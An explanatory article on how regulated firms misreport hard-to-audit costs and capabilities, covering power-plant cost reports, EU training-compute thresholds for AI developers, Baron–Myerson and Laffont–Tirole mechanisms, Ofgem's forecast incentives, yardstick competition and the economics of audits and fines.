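# Misreporting of costs and capabilities by regulated firms that are hard to audit

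## What regulated firms report about themselves, and why it is hard to check

Regulators often have to act on numbers about a firm's costs or abilities that only the firm knows. Economists call this private information. A firm misreports when its report differs from what it knows or could readily know. Misreporting includes lies, flattering definitions, late filings and silence. Fraud is the narrower case in which someone has proved intent.

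The owner of a gas-fired power plant, for example, tells the system operator (the body that decides which plants run and keeps the grid in balance) what the plant's fuel costs. An AI developer tells the European Commission how much computation it used to train a new model. Plant owners have reported costs since the break-up of Latin American power monopolies in the 1980s and early 1990s. AI developers have had to report to the Commission since August 2025.

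### How a reported cost becomes a price

A system operator has to match supply to demand hour by hour. It ranks the available plants by variable cost, the cost that rises with each unit produced, which for a gas plant is mostly fuel. This ranking is called the merit order. The operator runs the cheapest plant first, then the next cheapest, and so on until supply meets demand. The most expensive plant it needs sets the price that every running plant receives.

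*Economic Inefficiencies of Cost-based Electricity Market Designs* (Munoz, Wogrin and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example with a hydro plant, a coal plant and a gas plant of 100 megawatts each. Their costs are $5, $30 and $50 per megawatt-hour (the energy that one megawatt delivers in an hour). When demand is 150 megawatts, the hydro plant runs at full capacity, the coal plant supplies the other 50 and the gas plant is idle. The price is $30, so the hydro plant earns $25 above its cost on every megawatt-hour. When demand falls to 90 megawatts, the hydro plant can meet it alone and the price drops to $5.

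Now suppose that the coal plant's owner reports a cost of $45 instead of $30 in the busy hour. Gas is still more expensive at $50, so the ranking does not change and the same plants run, but the price rises to $45. The coal plant gains $15 on each of its 50 megawatt-hours, or $750 an hour. The hydro plant gains $1,500 an hour, although its owner reported nothing false. If one company owns both plants, one false report earns it $2,250 an hour. The gas plant limits how much the coal plant's owner can overstate its cost, because at a reported $51 the coal plant would rank behind gas.

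Reported costs matter most directly in cost-based markets, where plants may not bid freely and the operator uses audited costs instead. Chile, Peru, Bolivia, Brazil, Mexico and the countries of Central America have such markets. The Mexican operator applies a fuel-price formula to the technical data that firms report about their plants, and rejects any offer more than 10 percent away from the result (McRae, 2019, *Market power in cost-based wholesale electricity markets*). Several US markets let plants bid, but their operators also keep a cost estimate for each plant and substitute it for a bid that looks like an abuse of market power (Adelowo and Bohland, 2022, *Redesigning Automated Market Power Mitigation in Electricity Markets*).

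McRae simulated the coal-plant trick using real data from one evening hour of September 2018 in the Mexican market. He raised the reported cost of a single plant belonging to CFE Generation III, a large state-owned firm, by 1,000 pesos per megawatt-hour, and the market price rose from 2,523 to 2,703 pesos. The firm sold less power but took in 1.5 percent more revenue, because all its other plants received the higher price. The simulation leaves out the limits of the transmission grid. McRae also found that the big firms could barely move the price in most hours. The trick works in a small share of hours, when a small cut in one firm's output raises the price a lot.

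Owners sometimes have a reason to understate their costs. An owner who must pay for gas whether or not the plant burns it would rather run the plant, and reporting a low cost moves it up the order in which plants are called to run. Regulators who cannot see a firm's true cost sometimes let it keep extra profit, called an information rent, to give it a reason to report truthfully.

### How a compute count becomes a duty

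A current AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. To train it, the developer repeatedly feeds it examples, measures how badly it predicts them, and adjusts the parameters so that it does slightly better. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication.

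*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts the main training phase of Meta's Llama 3 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Developers train such models in data centres that hold tens of thousands of specialised chips, and a full run typically takes two to six months.

Regulators want to know what a model can do, but nobody can test a model before it exists. Developers can, however, estimate its training compute at the planning stage, and more compute has tended to produce more capable models. Lawmakers have therefore adopted compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which legal duties apply. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order of 2023 used one ten times higher. Above the EU threshold, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and its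 developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. They also describe it as reasonably straightforward for providers to estimate, which is true, but the Commission lacks the providers' logs and so cannot easily check their estimates.

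An AI developer gains from underreporting its compute only if the lower figure falls below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A power plant owner, by contrast, can gain a little from every extra dollar of reported cost, up to the point where the plant loses its place. A developer that used 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have to hide four-fifths of its run to escape the duties, while one that used 1.1 × 10^25 would have to hide less than a tenth. Even then, it might still not escape them, since the Commission can designate a model as risky on other grounds.

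The direction of misreporting could reverse if the rules changed. Erben and colleagues discuss one option, a moving threshold set at a tenth of the largest known training run, and warn that leading developers might time or shape their disclosures to influence it. A developer just above the threshold would presumably benefit if someone declared a very large run, because the threshold would rise.

No one knows how often developers distort these numbers. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) write in *Governing Through the Cloud* that oversight of the most advanced AI often relies on self-reporting and that the incentives to obfuscate are growing. This is an argument from developers' motives, and Erben and colleagues likewise call the verification problems theoretical.

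### What stands in the way of an audit

In an audit, the regulator or a third party checks a report against records, measurements or tests. A quantity is verifiable if an outsider can establish it well enough to support a penalty. The price on a fuel invoice is usually verifiable. Many other quantities are not, because they leave no record, because checking them costs too much or exposes secrets, or because their definitions are so loose that several answers are defensible.

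Opportunity cost is the standard example of a quantity without a record. It is what a firm gives up by using a resource now instead of in its best other use. Water behind a dam is free, but a hydro plant that releases it today cannot sell it tomorrow, when the price may be higher. Munoz and colleagues give the example of a 30-megawatt plant that can start only a limited number of times. The fuel for one start costs $1,000. If starting today rules out a start on a later day, when power will sell for $200 per megawatt-hour for four hours, the owner gives up $24,000 in revenue. After paying for fuel at $70 per megawatt-hour, the lost margin is $15,600, more than fifteen times the cost of the starting fuel. No invoice exists for this sum because it depends on a forecast of prices and on how many starts the plant has left. An owner who wants to report a bigger number can forecast higher prices.

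Gas contracts produce the same problem even when the paperwork is in order. Suppose the gas plant in the three-plant example has bought too much fuel under a take-or-pay contract, which obliges it to pay for an agreed quantity whether or not it takes the gas. An auditor who reads the contract will find a price equivalent to $50 per megawatt-hour, but the real cost of burning the gas depends on what else the owner could do with it. If the owner can resell the surplus for the equivalent of $27, the real cost is $27. If nobody will buy it and the contract imposes a penalty equivalent to $20 for gas not taken, the real cost is minus $20, and the owner would pay customers to take the power.

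How much this matters is disputed. Munoz and colleagues quote Steven Stoft's 2003 textbook, which held that opportunity costs are usually minimal for almost all plants other than hydro. They respond that limits on starts, rigid fuel contracts and environmental permits can also create opportunity costs, and they expect such cases to become more common as wind and solar power make the grid less predictable. Although nobody can look these costs up, they can be estimated. California's system operator now does this for plants with limits on starts or running hours, and lets owners submit the estimates. But the estimates come from a model, and a regulator would have a hard time punishing a firm for disagreeing with a model.

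In other cases the records exist but are hard for regulators to obtain. Gas trades on open markets, so a regulator can compare a reported gas price with a public benchmark. Coal is sold under privately negotiated contracts, and McRae cites American evidence that regulated plants paid far more varied prices for coal than for gas. Plant data are even harder to check. A plant's cost depends directly on its heat rate, the amount of fuel it burns for each unit of electricity, and Adelowo and Bohland write that regulators cannot verify what generators disclose about it. Three of the US operators therefore start from a plant's past accepted bids. Adelowo and Bohland tried that method on bids from Spain and Portugal, and it missed the plants' costs by €11.53 per megawatt-hour on average. Pooling similar plants and allowing for start-up costs cut the error to €2.77. They had to estimate the true costs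 from plant data, so both errors are differences between two estimates, but they give some idea of how much an outsider can learn without asking the firm.

Secrets are worth more in AI. Cloud companies, which rent computing power to many developers, already hold billing data and basic technical data on how customers use their chips. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to tell a large training run from other work and to estimate its size. Establishing which data a developer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, requires access to the developer's code and data. Cloud companies may refuse to share even the basic records, to protect their clients' confidentiality. Some developers own their data centres, so no independent company keeps records of what they run there.

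Loose definitions can make a firm's reports hard to check even when every record is open. For example, researchers disagree about which computations count towards a model's training. Many developers now train partly on synthetic data, which is text written by another AI model, and producing it takes compute too. A recital in the EU's AI Act lists generating synthetic data among the activities that count, but Erben and colleagues recommend leaving most of it out because a developer can reuse the same data for other models. A firm could follow either reading in good faith.

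Developers also have some choice in how they count training compute. They can work from the chips used and for how long, or from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 estimates and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer may use either method as long as the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary. If a training run comes to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP by the first method and the second gives a result 1.4 times smaller, the second count is 0.86 × 10^25. The second count is 29 percent lower, a difference smaller than the 30 percent margin, but it falls below the 10^25 threshold at which the duties apply.

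### The forms a misreport takes

The simplest form of misreporting is falsehood, where the firm knows one number and reports another. A generator overstates its heat rate, or a developer reports fewer operations than its logs contain. An owner of several plants can also falsely declare one of them out of order in an hour when supply is tight, and earn more on the rest. Power economists call the difficulty of disproving such claims the "sick day" problem. Real breakdowns often happen when plants are working hardest, so suspicious timing is only weak evidence that a breakdown was faked.

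Some inflated costs are reported accurately. McRae points out that when a higher fuel price raises a generator's profits, its fuel buyers have less reason to bargain hard. The generator then pays too much and reports exactly what it paid, so an audit of the invoices will find nothing wrong.

A favourable definition is harder to classify. The firm picks the one that suits it from several defensible readings. Mexican generators may ask for a different fuel-price index if the standard benchmark does not fit local conditions. The rule is sensible, but it also lets them seek an index that favours them. The developer that reports the lower of two compute counts is making the same kind of choice. Whether this is a misreport depends on what else the firm knows. If a developer's own engineers plan by the higher count but it reports the lower one, it is telling the regulator something it does not believe.

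How long a firm can delay notification depends on when it is considered to know that its model will meet the threshold. EU law gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the threshold or after it becomes known that the model will. Developers reserve chips months ahead, run small experiments in the weeks before training and commit the final resources days before it starts. Erben and colleagues would start the two weeks at that last commitment. A developer that claims it was certain only when the run ended would report an accurate number, but months later, when the model was already finished.

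Omission means the firm never tells the regulator the relevant fact. The owner of the gas plant with surplus fuel reports the contract price and does not mention the resale offer. A developer trains a model above the threshold and never declares it. Comparing the two methods of counting can expose an understated training run, but only if the developer has declared the run.

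## Why firms misreport, and what a regulator can do without an audit

Suppose a regulator needs 100 units from a single firm. Each unit costs the firm either 40 or 60 to make, and only the firm knows which. The regulator pays whatever unit cost the firm reports. A firm with a cost of 60 reports 60 and breaks even. A firm with a cost of 40 can also report 60, collect 6,000 for work that costs it 4,000, and keep the other 2,000. The regulator cannot tell from the report alone which of the two firms sent it.

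True costs can differ widely between plants. Wolak (2014), in *Regulating Competition in Wholesale Electricity Supply*, compares two gas-fired units when gas sells for $7 per million British thermal units (BTU, a measure of heat). The fuel cost is $63 per megawatt-hour for a unit that needs 9,000 BTU per kilowatt-hour, and $98 for one that needs 14,000.

Refusing to pay more than 40 would not help, because a firm whose cost really is 60 would stop supplying. An audit backed by a fine might deter the lie. A regulator that cannot audit can still announce in advance how much it will buy, and what it will pay, at each cost the firm might report.

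### What a truthful report costs

Say that a firm reporting 60 must supply q_H units for a total payment T_H, and a firm reporting 40 must supply q_L units for T_L. The high-cost firm has to cover its costs, so T_H must be at least 60 × q_H. A low-cost firm that pretended to be a high-cost one would collect the same payment and spend only 40 × q_H. It will therefore tell the truth only if the truth pays at least as well:

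T_L − 40 × q_L ≥ (60 − 40) × q_H

The right-hand side is the information rent, which is the cost difference times the output required of the high-cost firm. When q_H is 100, the rent is 2,000, as much as the low-cost firm could have gained by lying, so the regulator learns the firm's true cost but saves no money.

The regulator can reduce the rent by lowering q_H, the quantity it buys from any firm that reports 60, but not by changing how much the low-cost firm itself produces. A lower q_H makes the false report less attractive, so a smaller rent is enough to prevent it.

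How far the regulator should cut q_H depends on how much consumers value the lost units. Suppose they value the 100th unit at 60, the 99th at 61, and so on. If the regulator lowers q_H from 100 to 80, the rent falls from 2,000 to 1,600. But when the firm's cost really is 60, consumers lose 20 units that they valued at between 60 and 80, a net loss of about 200. If both costs are equally likely and the regulator cares only about consumers, it saves 400 half the time and loses 200 half the time, for an average gain of 100. It should stop at 80 units, because the next unit is worth 80 and costs 60, so cutting it would lose 20 and save 20 in rent.

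Under the complete scheme, a firm that reports a cost of 60 charges consumers 80, sells 80 units and hands over the 1,600 it earns above its reported cost. A firm that reports 40 charges 40, sells 120 units and receives a subsidy of 1,600. The low-cost firm makes 1,600 with either report, so a slightly larger subsidy is enough to make it report truthfully. A high-cost firm that reported 40 would lose 2,400 on its sales and receive only 1,600 in subsidy.

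### The Baron–Myerson rule

Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, solved this problem for a monopolist whose cost may lie anywhere in a range. When every unit costs the firm the same amount, their pricing rule is:

p(c) = c + (1 − α) × F(c) / f(c)

Here c is the unit cost the firm reports, and p(c) is the price it may then charge. F(c) is the probability the regulator assigns to the true cost being c or lower. The density f(c) measures how likely costs very close to c are. The regulator values one unit of benefit to consumers at 1 and one unit of the firm's profit at α, a weight between 0 and 1.

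The last term is a mark-up that reflects the same trade-off as the example. A higher price at c reduces output there, which lowers the rent of every firm with a cost below c (hence F) but loses sales if the cost really is c (hence f). If the regulator values profit as highly as consumer benefit, α is 1 and the mark-up disappears, since the rent only transfers money from consumers to the firm.

Suppose costs are spread evenly between 40 and 60, so that F(c)/f(c) equals c − 40. With α at 0, a firm with a cost of 40 charges 40, one with a cost of 50 charges 60, and one with a cost of 60 charges 80. With α at one half, the highest price is 70. The regulator combines each price with a subsidy or tax, so that a firm's profit equals the output required at each cost, summed from the firm's own cost up to 60. With the demand from the example and α at 0, the firm with a cost of 40 earns 2,000, compared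 with 2,200 if every firm charged its reported cost.

The formula holds as written when the resulting price rises steadily with the reported cost. Otherwise the regulator has to set the same price for some neighbouring costs. In both cases it has to know the demand curve, have a reasonable idea of the range of costs, and keep its word. A regulator that learned this year that a firm's cost is 40 would like to pay only 40 next year, and a firm that expects this will not reveal its cost.

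Many regulators cannot pay subsidies. *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers* (Amador and Bagwell, 2022) gives conditions under which a simple price cap is the best policy for such regulators. In the example, a cap of 60 keeps both types of firm in business, leaves the low-cost firm its full 2,000 and requires no cost report. When the conditions do not hold, the regulator may do better with a lower cap that drives out the highest-cost firms.

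What a regulator can achieve also depends on what the firm knows. *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Demand* (1988) models a firm that knows more about demand than the regulator does. If each extra unit costs more to make than the last, the regulator can get the firm to use that knowledge entirely for the public benefit. If each extra unit costs less than the last, the regulator gains nothing from the firm's knowledge and sets one price regardless of demand.

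*Antimonopoly regulation method based on perfect price discrimination* (Borokhov, 2015) proposes a related scheme for power plants, which would pay a generator what its output is worth to the rest of the market, plus or minus a fixed sum. The coal plant from the three-plant example has a true cost of $30 per megawatt-hour and replaces gas power costing $50. It would receive $50 for each of its 50 megawatt-hours whether it reported $30 or $45, so overstating its cost would gain it nothing. If it reported $51, it would lose its place to the gas plant and forgo $1,000 of margin.

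The fixed sum takes back the excess profit. To set it, the regulator has to estimate the plant's cost, and if the estimate is wrong by $5 per megawatt-hour, other market participants pay $250 too much or too little. The error changes their bills but not which plants run. The scheme is a theoretical proposal, and it works only if the firm cannot influence the fixed sum. If the regulator based next year's sum on this year's offers, the owner would again have a reason to overstate its cost.

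### Letting the firm choose its contract

Baron and Myerson assumed that the regulator never sees the firm's costs. In Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole's 1986 paper *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, the regulator can see what the firm spent once the work is done, but cannot tell how much of that spending the firm could have avoided by trying harder.

Such a regulator can offer a menu of contracts. Suppose one contract pays a fixed 5,000 for the 100 units and the other reimburses whatever the firm spends. A firm that can do the work for 4,000 takes the fixed payment and keeps 1,000. A firm that needs 6,000 would lose 1,000 on the fixed payment, so it chooses reimbursement. The regulator can tell from the choice whether the firm's cost is 4,000 or 6,000.

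The regulator cannot lower the fixed payment all the way to 4,000, because the low-cost firm would then choose reimbursement, let its spending rise and enjoy the easier life. The fixed payment has to leave that firm a profit worth at least as much to it as the easier life, and this profit is again an information rent. Full reimbursement also gives the high-cost firm no reason to economise. Laffont and Tirole's solution therefore uses contracts under which the firm bears part of any extra spending, and more efficient firms choose to bear a larger part.

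All of this requires realised cost to be observable. With a menu, the regulator doesn't have to check a forecast, but somebody still has to check the accounts. In *Cost Padding in Regulated Monopolies*, Bougheas and Worrall (2001) study a regulator that sees total spending but cannot separate necessary costs from padding. They find that the best contract tolerates some padding, because eliminating it would mean paying larger rents to low-cost firms. They point out that evidence of padding alone should not count as evidence of a breach under such a contract.

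Bougheas and Worrall collect cases from US military procurement, which show different forms of misreporting:

- In 1985 a grand jury indicted General Electric on charges of exaggerating the hours on employee time cards. That is alleged falsehood.
- In 1969 an appeals board found that McDonnell-Douglas had failed to disclose the hours it had actually spent making rocket motors, and held that the government was due a price cut of $54,235. That is omission.
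- A $436 hammer, often cited as a scandal, owed much of its price to overhead and labour costs that the Pentagon's own accounting rules assigned to it. That is closer to a favourable definition, and the buyer had written it.

### Ofgem's Information Quality Incentive

Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, used a menu of this kind. It sets years in advance how much the companies that own the wires and pipes may spend at their customers' expense. A company that spends less than its allowance keeps part of the difference, so it gains from a high forecast if the forecast raises the allowance. Ofgem's menu, the Information Quality Incentive, was meant to make an accurate forecast the most profitable one. The details below come from *British Gas Trading Limited*, the Competition and Markets Authority's decision on an appeal over the eight-year price control that began in 2015 for local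 electricity networks.

Ofgem first made its own estimate of a company's efficient spending, which is the benchmark of 100 here. The company's forecast, relative to that benchmark, then determined its allowance, its incentive rate and a reward or penalty. The allowance was three-quarters of the benchmark plus one-quarter of the forecast. The incentive rate, which was the share of any underspend the company kept and of any overspend it bore, fell as the forecast rose. The company also received an upfront reward for a low forecast or paid a penalty for a high one.

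Take a company that privately expects to spend 100 but forecasts 120. Its allowance is 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 120 = 105. It spends 100 and keeps half of the 5 left over, or 2.5. It also pays a penalty of 1.8, which leaves 0.7. If it honestly forecasts 100, it has nothing left over to share but receives a reward of 1.7.

| Forecast | Allowance | Incentive rate | Gain or loss after spending 100 | Upfront reward or penalty | Total |
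|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 97.5 | 65% | −1.6 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 60% | 0.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 110 | 102.5 | 55% | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 120 | 105 | 50% | 2.5 | −1.8 | 0.7 |
| 130 | 107.5 | 45% | 3.4 | −3.9 | −0.6 |

Without the upfront payment, the most profitable forecast in the table would be 130. The payment makes the honest forecast of 100 more profitable, but only slightly. A company that forecasts 110 instead loses 0.2 percent of the benchmark, and a cautious manager might accept that loss for a more comfortable allowance. The menu for gas distribution gave companies even less incentive to forecast accurately. Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018) gave a worked example in which a company that forecast £105 million and spent £85 million lost only £0.3 million by its inaccuracy.

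The calculation also treats the benchmark as fixed, but Ofgem built it partly from the companies' own submissions. A company had a further reason to forecast high if doing so could raise its benchmark.

In the 2015 price control, all five company groups that went through the full process submitted cost forecasts above Ofgem's benchmark, by between 3.8 and 13.4 percent. UK Power Networks, which had the largest gap, stood to lose £344.6 million if it spent what it had forecast and to gain £75.3 million if it spent what Ofgem thought efficient. Either it expected the higher costs or it was counting on spending less than it had forecast.

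By 2018, more than halfway through the controls in three of the four network sectors, Ofgem had some evidence on actual spending. It found that companies had systematically forecast more than they now expected to spend, with the excess ranging from 1 to 23 percent across the groups in its chart. Ofgem acknowledged that some of this could be real savings, which are hard to distinguish from inflated forecasts because both leave a company under budget.

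Ofgem had also changed the menu after the companies filed their plans. It had promised that a forecast equal to its benchmark would earn no upfront reward or penalty. It then tightened its estimates of input prices and smart-grid savings, which left every company above the benchmark, and moved the break-even point from 100 to 102.9. Ofgem estimated that moving the break-even point cost consumers about £290 million.

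British Gas, which pays to use the networks, appealed, arguing that the change could not improve plans that companies had already submitted and would teach them to expect leniency. Ofgem replied that companies would stop providing good information if tougher estimates could wipe out every reward, and that those estimates had cut the companies' allowances by about £750 million. British Gas answered that consumers would have had that saving anyway. The Authority partly upheld the complaint, and its decision reduced the networks' revenue by about £105 million, according to *Electricity distribution*, a summary by the economics consultancy Oxera.

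### What replaced it

The high forecasts led Ofgem to reconsider the incentive and drop it for the next round of price controls. Ofgem had considered a stronger version, in which the company that forecast 105 and spent 85 would have lost 2 instead of 0.3. It also looked at a scheme from the water regulator, Ofwat, that gives companies with low forecasts a larger share of their savings. But Ofgem questioned whether companies would submit demanding forecasts if the regulator might use them to set lower allowances. This is a commitment problem, which the Baron–Myerson rule assumes does not arise.

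Another option made the company's share depend on how well Ofgem could judge the costs independently. In Ofgem's illustration, a company plans to spend 1,000. Ofgem applies a share of 50 percent to the 600 it can estimate and zero to the 400 it cannot. The company's overall share is 30 percent, so it gains less from underspending when Ofgem has to rely on its word. Oxera (2020) reports that Ofgem proposed rates of this kind for the next price control of local electricity networks, along with a separate Business Plan Incentive.

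The price controls that began in April 2026 cover electricity transmission, gas transmission and gas distribution until March 2031. Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations Overview Document* (2025) sets the company's share of overspends and underspends at 39 percent in gas transmission and uses a stepped rate in electricity transmission. Ofgem chooses these rates partly based on how confident it is in its cost estimates. Across the three sectors, Ofgem allowed 85 percent of the baseline spending that the companies requested, according to Oxera (2025).

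The Business Plan Incentive rewards or penalises firms according to the completeness, cost and quality of their plans. It can raise or lower a firm's return on equity by up to 60 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The results ranged from −11.6 to +11.8 basis points. Cadent, a gas distributor, gained the most, £26.1 million over five years, while SGN, another gas distributor, lost £16.8 million.

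These rewards depend heavily on Ofgem's own models. In the draft decision, Northern Gas Networks was due 37.3 basis points for the costs that Ofgem judged by comparison with other companies. The figure fell to −0.4 after Ofgem received updated cost information and corrected an error in its gas distribution model. According to an assessment the company commissioned, the incentive favours ambitious forecasts and gives little weight to a company's record of meeting them. Ofgem declined to change the scheme, reasoning that the companies had already submitted their plans and a change could no longer affect their behaviour. British Gas had made the same argument against Ofgem in the appeal.

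Ofgem also relies less on forecasts than it used to. For electricity transmission, it approved £10.7 billion at the start of a five-year period in which the companies may need more than £70 billion, and it will release more as needs and costs become clearer. It ties some allowances to the amount of work done and others to published price indexes, so companies gain nothing by exaggerating their forecasts of those prices.

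Some information rent remains. Frontier Economics' *Incentive implications of Ofgem's outperformance wedge* uses the term "informational wedge" for the extra return that investors earn when a company beats its targets. A fully informed regulator would set targets that the company could meet but not beat.

### Comparing firms with each other

A regulator can rely less on what a firm reports about its costs if it can also see the costs of similar firms. In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985), Andrei Shleifer proposed paying each firm according to the average cost of the others. Suppose four firms have unit costs of 40, 50, 50 and 60. The firm with a cost of 40 receives the average of 50, 50 and 60, or 53.3. If it reported 60, it would still receive 53.3, and only its rivals would be paid more. The firm also keeps everything it saves by cutting its own costs.

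The firm with a cost of 60 receives 46.7 and loses money on every unit. That is fair if the firm is badly run, but not if its costs are high because it serves mountain villages, so the regulator has to adjust for differences that firms cannot control. Adelowo and Bohland used this kind of yardstick when they pooled similar power plants to estimate their costs. Ofgem credited its comparisons of the local electricity networks with savings of more than £700 million, although it gave that figure while defending its decisions to British Gas.

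Yardsticks fail when firms cooperate. Suppose two firms each have a cost of 40 per unit, and each is paid whatever cost the other reports. If they agree to report 60, each gains 2,000 on 100 units. Neither has a reason to break the agreement, since an honest report would lower its partner's payment and leave its own unchanged. Yardsticks are harder to manipulate when the regulator observes actual spending, as Shleifer assumed, because the firms would then have to waste real money to keep the yardstick high.

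Firms with the same owner can coordinate without an agreement. The 14 local electricity networks in the 2015 price control belonged to six groups, according to FTI Consulting's *Ofgem's RIIO-ED1 slow-track draft determinations*. One group owned four of them and settled early, leaving ten networks with five owners. Ofgem gave networks in the same group equal incentives. The companies told the Competition and Markets Authority that this kept owners from shifting costs between their networks to suit the rules. In gas transmission, Ofgem regulates a single company, National Gas, and has no domestic rival to compare it with.

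### Firms that want to look both strong and weak

Sometimes a firm has reasons to misreport in both directions. Tracy Lewis and David Sappington called these reasons "countervailing incentives" in a 1989 paper, *Countervailing Incentives in Agency Problems*, and showed that a regulator can benefit from them. In their model, a firm with a high cost per unit has a low fixed cost, for example because it invested less in equipment.

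Suppose the firms in the example from the beginning of the section also have fixed costs, 3,000 for the firm with a unit cost of 40 and 1,000 for the firm with a unit cost of 60. The regulator knows which fixed cost goes with which unit cost and pays both based on the firm's report. A low-cost firm that claims a unit cost of 60 still collects an extra 2,000 on 100 units, but it is paid 2,000 too little for its fixed cost. It gains nothing by lying, so the regulator does not have to pay a rent or cut output. If a firm that reports 40 must supply 120 units, a high-cost firm would lose money by reporting 40, because it would gain 2,000 on the fixed cost but lose 2,400 on the units.

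These numbers were chosen to balance. If the fixed costs differed by only 500, the low-cost firm would still gain 1,500 by lying, and the regulator would again have to pay it a rent.

Fast-tracking, under which Ofgem approved the best plans early in the 2015 control, countered the usual temptation to forecast high. Fast-tracked companies received an upfront reward of 2.5 percent of their total spending. Under Ofgem's original terms, a company that just matched the benchmark but missed the fast track would have received no reward. The companies argued that this gap could tempt them to forecast too low in order to qualify. If the reward for low forecasts is too large, firms will understate their costs instead of overstating them.

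The same conflict arises when a firm has two audiences. A utility may want to look expensive to the regulator that sets its prices and efficient to its lenders. Similarly, an AI developer may want a model to look powerful to customers and harmless to regulators. The two motives restrain each other only if both audiences see the same report, because otherwise the firm can tell each one something different.

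## How audits, penalties and voluntary correction deter false reports

Paying firms information rents to report truthfully is expensive. A regulator that can check at least some reports may be able to spend less by making false reports unprofitable. Whether this works depends on how often the regulator catches a false report and how much the firm then loses.

### How often a regulator has to check

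Suppose a false report earns a firm a gain G. The regulator audits the firm with probability p, and an audit always exposes the lie. If the firm then pays a fine F but keeps its gain, it expects to pay p × F for lying. The lie does not pay if

pF ≥ G

If a firm gains 10 million from a false report and the fine is 1 million, no audit probability is high enough to deter it, because the firm ends up 9 million ahead even if an audit is certain.

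Now suppose the regulator also takes back the gain. The liar keeps G with probability 1 − p and pays F with probability p, so lying does not pay if pF ≥ (1 − p)G. This rearranges to

p ≥ G / (G + F)

With the same numbers, p has to be at least 10/11, or 91 percent. The regulator would have to audit almost every report. Larger fines bring the figure down quickly:

| Fine, for a gain of 10 million | Audit probability needed if the firm keeps the gain | Audit probability needed if it loses the gain |
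|---|---|---|
| 1 million | No probability is enough | 91% |
| 10 million | 100% | 50% |
| 40 million | 25% | 20% |
| 90 million | 11% | 10% |

Statutes cap fines, courts resist disproportionate penalties, and a firm cannot pay more than it owns. These limits keep regulators from combining huge fines with very few audits, which would in theory be the cheapest policy because audits cost money. PJM, which runs the largest US power market, calculates its penalties for false cost offers by formula, and the EU's AI Act ties its maximum fines to a developer's turnover.

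To take back the gain, the regulator also has to know how large it was. In the three-plant example, an owner of both the coal plant and the hydro plant earned $2,250 an hour from one false report of the coal plant's cost, but only $750 of that went to the coal plant. A regulator that recovers just the coal plant's overcharge leaves the owner with $1,500. If the chance of detection is one half, the fine has to be $3,750 for each hour of lying, compared with $2,250 if the regulator recovered everything.

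In these formulas, p is the chance that a false report ends in a penalty, which is lower than the chance of an audit. Suppose the regulator audits half of all reports, its auditors recognise 60 percent of the false ones they examine, and it wins 80 percent of the resulting cases. Then p is 24 percent, and the fine must be almost 32 million to deter a false report that gains the firm 10 million.

Frequent reporting helps the regulator by making it more likely that a firm will be audited. A generator that files its costs every day, with a 1 percent chance of an audit each time, has a 97 percent chance of at least one audit within a year. If that audit leads the regulator to check earlier reports, the generator could lose what it gained from all the false ones. A firm that files only one report, about a single project, has a 1 percent chance of being audited.

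### Which reports to check

In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), Robert Townsend studied ventures in which one party sees the outcome and the other must pay for an inspection to learn it. Suppose an investor puts in 100 and the owner promises to pay back 110. If the owner pays the 110, the investor doesn't need to inspect the books. If the owner claims to have only 80, the investor pays for an inspection and takes all the money the venture has. An owner who really has 150 would therefore lose all of it by claiming 80, which is more than the 110 he promised to pay.

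This arrangement is ordinary debt, in which bankruptcy serves as the inspection. It saves money because the investor inspects only when the owner's report would excuse the owner from paying. A regulator can also inspect selectively, for example by checking power plants' reports of high costs but not low ones, or by looking most closely at compute counts just below a threshold. This method doesn't catch firms that file no report, because the regulator has nothing to select for inspection.

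David Baron and David Besanko modeled audits of a regulated firm that privately knows its costs in *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* (1984). The regulator can examine the firm's actual cost after production and fine the firm if that cost is too low for what it reported. The regulator concentrates its audits on firms that report high costs.

A regulator can deter false reports with audits, rents or a mix of the two. The supplier of 100 units, whose unit cost is either 40 or 60, gains 2,000 if its cost is 40 and it claims 60. Suppose a firm caught lying must repay that gain and the law allows a fine of at most another 2,000. If the regulator audits half of all reports of 60, the firm gains nothing on average by lying, so the regulator need not leave it any rent. If the regulator audits only a quarter of them, lying still earns 1,000 on average, so the regulator has to leave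 a rent of 1,000. If both costs are equally likely and the regulator wants only to minimize what consumers pay, it should pay for audits as long as each costs less than 4,000.

When the threat of an audit makes every firm report truthfully, audits find nothing, and a regulator that decides each year whether to audit would be tempted to stop and save the money. Jaag (2026), in *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria*, therefore assumes that the regulator commits in advance to a fixed audit frequency. A statute that sets the number of audits could secure this commitment, as could a budget that the regulator can spend only on audits.

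### Certificates or random audits

A regulator could also have someone certify every report before relying on it. Jaag compares this with random audits in a model of an economy with two groups of producers. The regulator sees their average activity but not which group has specialised in which direction, and it needs to know this to send a public service to the right group. It can pay a fixed sum for a certificate that shows how each group has specialised, or it can ask a representative of one group and audit the answer at random. The representative would like the service for that group in either case.

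In Jaag's model, the minimum audit probability is (G + δ) / (G + F), where G is the firm's gain from a false report, F is the fine, and δ is a safety margin in case the regulator has underestimated the gain. With a gain of 10 million, a fine of 40 million and a margin of 2 million, the regulator has to audit 24 percent of reports, compared with 20 percent without the margin.

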